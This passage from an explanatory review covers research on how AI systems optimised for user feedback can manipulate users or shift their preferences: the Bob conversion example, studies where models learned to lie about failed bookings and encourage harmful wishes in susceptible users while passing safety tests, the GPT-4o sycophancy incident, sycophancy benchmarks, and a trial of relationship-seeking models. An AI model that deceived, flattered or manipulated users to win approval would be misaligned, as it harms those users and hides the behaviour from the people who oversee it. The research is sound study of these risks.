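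| Bob's state when he scores | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The usual training objective adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time of each action:

$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here *R* is the score, *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the outside world at turn *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the system's action, θ<sub>t</sub> is Bob's cognitive state, and *H* is the horizon, the number of turns that the objective counts. The original Bob scores the first conspiracy item −100. It converts him, so he scores every later item +100. The table compares this objective with two others, which use only the original Bob's scores or only those of Bob as he is at the end:

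| Horizon | Leave Bob alone every turn | Show content every turn, scored at the time | Same, scored by the original Bob | Same, scored by Bob at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

When Bob scores each action as it happens, influencing him raises the system's total score if the horizon is at least three turns. The system loses 100 points once for converting him, then gains 100 points on every later turn.

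A smaller gain would also be enough. If the converted Bob scored each item only 11, one point more than the original Bob gives for being left alone, influence would still be the best policy for horizons of 112 turns or more. Lena talks to the captain most evenings, so at one turn an evening she would reach 112 turns in about four months. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two cognitive states and a permanent change from one to the other. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher by any fixed amount, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

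One objection is that Bob's first score should have been far lower than −100 if he hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one version is worth as much as a point from the other, which philosophers dispute. The example shows that an ordinary-looking objective can reward influence, but it contains no data on how easily real people change or how they would score a system afterwards.

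An influence incentive isn't necessarily bad for the user. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers to describe an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman off the couch, and she is later glad it did.

If the system scores every turn by Bob's original preferences, it has no incentive to show him conspiracy content, because converting him doesn't improve the score. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him the content. If he later lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in, because it would still score by his old preferences. Asking him for his preferences again from time to time may not prevent this lock-in, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

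Scoring by original preferences can also change a person as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is. They compare eight objectives, and each either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful.

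### What a shorter horizon fixes

Shortening the horizon prevents some kinds of influence. A model can't learn a plan that takes ten turns if its training covers only two, and training won't favour influence that lowers reward at first and raises it only after the horizon ends. In the Bob example, a system with a two-turn horizon does not influence Bob.

Other kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so it can be the best choice at a horizon of one. Only a longer horizon accounts for the lost trust, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon can also reward building an addictive habit, so removing one kind of influence may introduce another.

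A short horizon also fails when the user gives the score after being influenced. In the last column of the table, influence is rewarded even at a horizon of one, because the converted Bob gives all the scores. People rate chatbots in much the same way, by reading a reply and then judging it. Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as similar to this kind of scoring, which would reward a model for winning approval by flattering users or hiding information.

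### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn such behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. The researchers then retrained the model on the results, using a method that needs only good and bad examples, and repeated the process. Another language model played the users, in four settings:

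| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | The user trying the act, enjoying it and rating later replies more highly | To leave out the risks |
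| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

The advice setting is the closest to Bob's case, because the model affects what the user does and the user then gives higher ratings. In the therapy setting, the simulated users already wanted encouragement, and each conversation was a single exchange. The model learned to exploit that desire, and the experiment did not test whether it could change the users' preferences. The results are therefore better evidence that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour than that it can shift preferences.

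Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice, because treating the two groups differently earned the most approval overall. A model trained on paid annotators' ratings usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can't target people like this. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if a developer trains a separate adapter for each user.

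Adding ordinary safety data to each round of training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking.

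Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in the most harmful models. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. An average over ordinary prompts can easily miss behaviour that only a few users trigger, so developers need to examine conversations like the ones they trained on.

The simulated users limit what these results can show about people. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the users would reward, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the findings matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback like this, but they don't measure how many do. They also tried training over as many as ten turns, but this was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two. The experiments therefore don't show whether a longer horizon makes a language model more manipulative,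 as the Bob example suggests it could.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tested training of this kind on real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a reply would get a "love" reaction. Users give one to only about 1 in 1,000 messages. The researchers then trained a chatbot with 70 billion parameters on three rewards: annotators' judgements of helpfulness, their judgements of safety, and predicted love reactions. They compared three versions in a randomised test, with at least a million prompts for each:

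| Version | Weights for helpfulness, safety and love | Change in love reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% |

If the baseline rate was 1 in 1,000, a 28% increase means about 1.3 in 1,000. According to the paper's introduction, training kept the model helpful and safe, but its helpfulness and safety scores both fell, and the version with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness. Its replies also became more "positive and bubbly".

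Putting too much weight on love reactions led the model to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because users often react with a heart when they end a conversation on a good note. Chai's labels penalised polite farewells, so they would have pushed a model in the opposite direction.

The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely like being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to counteract their effect. Their experiment shows that training a model on reactions changes its behaviour and increases the reactions it gets from real people, but it didn't test whether those people's preferences changed.

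On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

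OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Han and colleagues' weights show how this can happen. Their aggressive version kept the helpfulness weight at 0.7 but added a weight of 0.3 for love, which reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%. OpenAI doesn't publish its own weights or say what its main signal measured. It calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

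Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added as a reward, so the user test was poorly suited to showing that users were approving of the wrong things.

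By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The company's account gives no results from these commitments.

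OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the company would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent, as with clickbait. It would not help with users whom the flattery had changed, since they, like the converted Bob, might be just as satisfied a year later. The incident shows that a model can become noticeably more sycophantic while its test results look good, but OpenAI's accounts don't report whether the update changed what anyone wanted.

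### A procedure for an assessor

An assessor should begin by listing everything that affects which model users get, including the training rewards, the filters that select training examples, and the measures the company uses to choose which version to release. The list should also include the relative weights, because adding a new reward can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one is unchanged.

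For each item on the list, the assessor then finds out whose judgement it records and when that person gives it. The last step is to ask whether the score would rise if the user changed. For a companion like Lena's captain, the answers might look like this:

| What the company rewards | Who provides the score, and when | Would a changed Lena raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two replies | A paid annotator, after reading both | No, though a reply can still mislead the annotator |
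| A heart or thumbs up | Lena, just after the reply | Yes, if the reply changes her view before she taps |
| Two further messages | Nobody judges; the app counts what Lena does next | Yes, if she becomes less willing to leave |
| Activity after 30 days, used to choose a version | Nobody judges; the app counts visits over a month | Yes, and a slow change has time to pay off |
| A reward model fitted to January's choices and never updated | Lena, in January | No, but it may hold her to tastes she has outgrown |

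When a model is shared, some of the feedback that affects Lena comes from other people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary user accounts could spread false information through a model's replies. The assessor should therefore check who can contribute feedback as well as what it measures.

If changing users could raise the score, the assessor can test whether this is happening. The company would randomly assign some users to the new version and others to the old one for a few months. Both groups, including anyone who had quit, would then rate the same set of replies from the two versions, without knowing which version produced each reply. If people who had used the new version rated its replies more highly than the other group did, part of its apparent success would come from its effect on users.

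## Testing whether knowing the user makes the model agree too readily

Giving a model more information about the user can make it more sycophantic, even without further training. OpenAI saw some signs of this in the GPT-4o incident, and several groups have since measured how often models wrongly agree with users, with and without a profile or a record of past conversations.

Agreement matters to the feedback loop because it can strengthen a view that the system then records. Suppose Lena tells the captain that her sister was selfish to miss her birthday. The captain agrees, and Lena becomes surer of it. The app adds "hurt by selfish sister" to its memory, so the captain takes her side sooner next time, and she approves of that reply too. The app now treats Lena's view of her sister as settled, though its own replies helped strengthen it.

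There is some evidence for parts of this cycle. Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that repeated exchanges with an AI system can amplify people's biases, according to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research in which conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is a correlation, and people with strong delusions may talk for longer anyway.

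### Deciding whether a claim deserves agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), measured sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Counting how often a model agrees with the user would be simpler, but agreement is often appropriate. A tester therefore has to establish first whether the user's claim deserves agreement.

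Say Lena's father has arthritis, and the captain has two possible replies to whatever she suggests:

| Lena's claim | "You're right, go ahead" | "The evidence doesn't support that" |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle exercise can ease arthritis, so Dad should try swimming | Correct | Needless pushback |
| Turmeric cures arthritis, so Dad can stop his tablets | Inappropriate agreement | Correct |

A test that counted only agreement would give the same score, 50%, to a model that got both cases right and a model that got both wrong.

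Many claims are harder to classify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, and unverifiable. If Lena says her manager shouted at her, the model can't verify it, and sympathy is appropriate. One message can also mix claims that deserve different responses. In one of their examples, a user says that their landlord ignored black mould for six months, that their daughter developed breathing problems, and that they plan to ruin the landlord's ratings from several accounts. A good reply accepts the grievance and objects to the fake reviews.

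A language model labels each claim and rates the reply on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Fixed rules then determine whether the reply was appropriate for that claim. On 299 test replies, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers in 92% of cases. In all 24 disagreements, the grader labelled the reply as inappropriate agreement and the researchers' majority did not. The measured rates of inappropriate agreement are therefore probably too high, and differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

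### What human raters reward

Many researchers trace sycophancy to human feedback. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, for example, describes it as a possible result of RLHF aligning a model too strongly with users' views. If raters generally reward flattery, they should prefer agreeable replies even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website voted on replies, and in Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose between them.

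| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap for inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The first gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column shows the same calculation based only on whether each reply agreed inappropriately.

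Raters tend to prefer agreeable replies, often when the user deserves agreement. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap in favour of agreeable replies was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 4 in Community Alignment. In all three collections, raters also tended to reject replies that wrongly challenged the user. Part of their preference for agreement is therefore a preference for replies that don't dispute true claims.

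These results weaken the claim that models flatter because raters generally like flattery, but they don't rule out human feedback as a cause. When users were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so it depends heavily on who is choosing and what they have been asked to judge. A model trained mostly on valid claims could also learn that agreeing earns reward, and then agree with false claims too. And training can enlarge a small preference, as it does in the retraining loop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy the gaps would produce.

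### What an automated judge rewards

Developers also use language models instead of human raters to judge replies, and give them written grading instructions called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric for a pleasant quality can accidentally reward sycophancy. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from about 3,600 that other researchers had catalogued in real conversations with AI. The language model Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

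For each of the 20 values, the researchers trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one with a rubric for that value and one with a rubric for the opposite quality. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, and the others in 36.93%. The difference grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points, and was in the same direction for every value. Training with a neutral judge gave a rate of 37.89%, so emphasising the values raised the rate by only about 2 points, and the opposite rubrics lowered it by about 1.

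With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training with a well-meant rubric can make a model sycophantic, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in commercial training. A company that tells its judge to reward a supportive captain should still check what the rubric counts as support.

### What a profile adds

To test the effect of knowing the user, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages from 953 invented people. Each message tempts the model to validate a doubtful claim. In one, a student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether this is the right approach. Fourteen models answered the messages, with different material placed before them:

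| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the sender | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 (could be chance) |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Sender's past conversations, no profile | +1.70 |
| A different person's past conversations, no profile | +2.2 |
| Sender's profile, then the maths, science and coding conversation | +2.42 |
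| Sender's profile, then the sender's past conversations | +3.53 |

With no added material, the models agreed inappropriately in about 22% of cases on average, and adding the sender's profile raised this to about 29%. The rate rose for all 14 models, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Newer models weren't always less affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose by about 9 points and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 2, although the older model started at 48%, twice the newer model's starting rate.

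The user's manner made a larger difference than the profile. Without any profile, the average rate was 34% when the user signalled that they didn't want disagreement, and 14% when they invited criticism. If Lena writes as though the matter is settled, the captain is more likely to go along with her, whatever the app has stored.

The profile had an effect only when it matched the sender, partly because of how the researchers built the test. The model that wrote the messages picked a detail about each person that would make disagreement awkward, such as pride in being rational, and based the claim on it. The matching profile then supplied that detail. Real profiles are less complete, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use.

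SycoDrift also includes no correct user claims, so it can't show whether a profile makes a model worse at resisting errors or more agreeable about everything, including things the user has right. It would need correct claims, like Lena's suggestion about swimming, to show whether agreement with those also rose.

### Real conversations and memory systems

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum, choosing cases where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't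 suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

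GPT 5.1 did not become measurably more sycophantic when it received personal context. The result for Llama 4 Scout is harder to interpret because the researchers had to exclude 38% of its conversation contexts after its replies turned into gibberish. Its sycophancy also rose by 15 points when it received conversations that had nothing to do with any student, so personal information can't explain the whole increase.

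Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a profile raised its rate of sycophancy by 45 points in one and about 2 in the other. The studies used different tasks and different prompts. Jain and colleagues told the model to personalise its reply when they gave it the profile, and they suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. The design supports this, because every student's profile came before the same ten conflicts and so often had little bearing on the question. Sycophancy also didn't change significantly with how well a model had understood a student's personality.

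Understanding the user did matter for what Jain and colleagues call perspective sycophancy, where a model presents a subject from the user's point of view without openly agreeing. They asked two models to explain policies on ten American political topics, and students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Access to the students' conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it couldn't infer them. Lena may find this kind of slant harder to notice than open agreement.

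*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 questions to test complete memory systems for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal details, repeating the same details, and sycophancy. For instance, if a user who often talks about cooking asks how two web protocols differ, a good reply leaves cooking out. Across six models, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

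Less than a quarter of the questions test sycophancy, so the overall figure doesn't measure it. But the separate scores on those questions also fell. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting users' factual errors and 83 for not automatically taking their side in moral disputes. With the four memory systems, it scored between 38 and 44 on errors and between 43 and 51 on disputes.

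Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved memories even for unrelated questions. The models then gave each word of memory, on average, more than twice as much weight as each word of the question. Filtering or condensing the memories helped a little, but the methods that reduced these faults the most often made the model worse at recalling what it should know about the user. Any rule restricting the use of profiles has to take this loss into account.

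### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's agreement affects users. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one post about someone who hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

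Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item on a seven-point scale after affirmation than after disapproval:

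| Item | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, participants who received affirmation were about 25% more convinced that they were right, 10% less willing to make amends and 13% more inclined to return than those who met with disapproval. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

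Whether a reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. It also didn't matter whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. So a captain with a cooler manner could mislead Lena just as easily if he still took her side.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. This fits the 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena, which also involved people who were wrong about moral or personal matters. Human feedback may not explain flattery well in general, but it may still encourage it when people ask about their own quarrels, as they often do with a companion chatbot.

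The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from disapproval. No forum had judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some participants may have been right, and affirming them would have been appropriate. The live chats show that agreement influences people's judgement, but the evidence that it can do so when they are wrong comes from the imagined dilemmas.

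Cheng and colleagues took their measurements right after a single exchange. An app could record a strengthened view as Lena's preference only if the view lasted at least until she next opened the app, and the experiments didn't follow anyone for that long.

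## Measuring whether companions and assistants change what users want

Several groups of researchers have followed people for days or weeks to find out whether a companion or assistant changes what they want.

A convincing trial would ask people the same questions before and after they use a companion or assistant. It would assign people at random, because those who choose a companion app differ from those who don't. They may, for example, have downloaded it because they already wanted company. Participants would use the system repeatedly, since people can like something at first just because it is new. The researchers would also record something participants do, because it is easy to say that you'd use a companion again. Finally, some participants would get a version of the system that has no information about them. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether personalisation had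 changed what people want or whether daily conversation with any chatbot would have done the same.

People also answer the same question differently from day to day without having changed their minds. To distinguish this inconsistency from real change, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trains a small model on each participant's answers from one session and tests it on that person's later sessions. The model's error should stay about the same if the answers are merely inconsistent, but grow over time if the person's preferences are changing. Random assignment also helps, because inconsistent answers should affect every group about equally.

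### A month with a steered model

Hannah Kirk, who led the PRISM-X experiment on fine-tuned models, also led a trial with most of these features, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, who talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, through behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user.

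They could have written an instruction such as "act like a close friend", but users can talk a model out of its instructions. They changed the model's activations instead, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while processing text. If *h* is the list at one layer, the steered model uses

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where *v* is a fixed steering vector and λ sets the dose. To find *v*, the researchers generated about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training adjusted *v* until adding it made the first kind of reply more probable and subtracting it made the second kind more probable. The underlying model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, stayed the same. In a test at strong doses, simulated users asked the model to change its manner, and its relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.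 Models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points.

Each participant got one of five doses, from −1 to +1, at random. Each was also randomly assigned a topic, either their emotional wellbeing or UK policy, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. A further 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

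The vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than the trial used. People who had a warmer model therefore probably had a more agreeable one too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreeableness.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing after it stops being fun. If Lena enjoyed the captain's stories less each week but felt a stronger pull to open the app, the app would still record high engagement.

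Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how engaging and how likeable the model was. These are ratings, so "engaging" here doesn't mean measured use. For wanting, they asked each week how sad people were that their conversations had finished. Before and after the trial, they also asked how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future. The table compares people who had relationship-seeking models with people who had relationship-avoiding ones, in points out of 100:

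| Measure | Average difference | How it changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness that conversations had finished | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
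| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

Ratings of how engaging the models were fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from people finding the relationship-avoiding models more engaging. The relationship-seeking models lost only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, so people were still far from disliking them.

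The trial's most direct evidence of a preference shift is people's intention to seek AI companionship. After adjusting for people's answers before the trial, Kirk and colleagues found that those who used relationship-seeking models scored 5.83 points higher (margin of error about 2.6). The question was about AI companionship in general, so the effect wasn't limited to the model people had been using. But the figure is a difference between two groups, so part of it could come from cold models putting people off. Talking about emotional matters rather than policy had a slightly larger effect, of 7.5 points. Among people who had only one session, the relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference a month later.

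The increase in sadness is harder to interpret because most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, along with a paid daily activity.

The trial's main behavioural measure came at the end, when the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra pay. Of the participants, 44% said goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models, but the least relationship-seeking models also got many, so the two halves of the range didn't differ significantly. These results are therefore less clear than those from the questionnaires.

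### The dose with the largest effect

Ratings, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, where users may have found the displays of emotion excessive. A company that tuned warmth to get the best ratings would therefore end up near the setting that produced the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Newer models scored higher, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28. Many of the models were general-purpose assistants, so people may encounter a good deal of this behaviour without downloading a companion app.

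To look at individuals, the researchers fitted one trend to each person's liking and another to their sadness at the end of each week. They then sorted people by whether each trend rose or fell:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They treat rising wanting with falling liking as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, which fits rates of roughly 25% and 21%. The estimate was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking model and people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

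The sorting behind these estimates uses only the direction of each trend, so it could include someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and who was sorry when the study ended. The researchers tested only for an increase, and the 1-in-23 result would be borderline in a test that allowed for a change in either direction. The pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis, and the trial compared two kinds of AI, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many companion users become dependent.

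### No benefit to health, and the comparisons that were not random

Growing attachment would be less worrying if the conversations were doing people good. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection with standard questionnaires before and after the month. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations) or social health (0.04 ± 0.06). These narrow margins of error make even a modest benefit over four weeks unlikely. People did feel a little better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

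At the end of the month, people who had discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may have done harm, or the policy conversations may have done some good.

To find out which, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one session. Those who debated policy for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who discussed their emotions were about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations take up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. The paper reports a gain from policy debates of 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25. The interval isn't centred on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

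This comparison wasn't randomised, because the single-session and month-long studies recruited people separately. The same problem affects two other findings. People had twice the odds of saying goodbye after a month as after one session, and they were more inclined to seek companionship. Differences between the two groups of recruits could partly explain both results. Only the dose, the topic and the memory setting were randomly assigned, and every group used AI.

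### Five days of personalised advice

Kirk and colleagues treated memory as a secondary question, whereas Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made personalisation the main question of *Tailored to you*. They had people talk to a language model about their relationships, on subjects such as setting boundaries, for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The analysis covers 992 people who completed every session, out of 1,107 who began.

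Participants first filled in a long survey about their personality, life events and hobbies. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the model. One version received a summary of the user's survey answers, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received nothing about the user.

The table gives effects as Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For the daily measures, Akbulut and colleagues divided by the variation left after accounting for each person's usual level, which makes their figures larger than an ordinary calculation would.

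| Outcome | Change per day without personalisation | Effect of memory | Effect of survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model | +0.19 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Perceived competence of the model | +0.15 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Self-reported depth of disclosure | +0.12 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Personal details disclosed, from the transcripts | +0.13 | Rose faster, by 0.08 a day | No significant difference on average |
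| Willingness to take the model's advice | +0.08 | −0.35 on the first day | −0.41 on the first day, then rose faster |
| Finding it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Asked only before and after | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| Comfort asking a human expert for advice | Asked only before and after | Not significant | +0.29 |

By the fifth day, closeness had risen by about 0.76 on this scale. Averaged over the five days, neither personalised group differed from the unpersonalised one by more than 0.08. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure explains most of the change. The trial shows clearly that personalisation added little, but the evidence for exposure is weaker because there was no comparison group without the chatbot. Each day also had a different topic, and the later topics may have led people to open up more.

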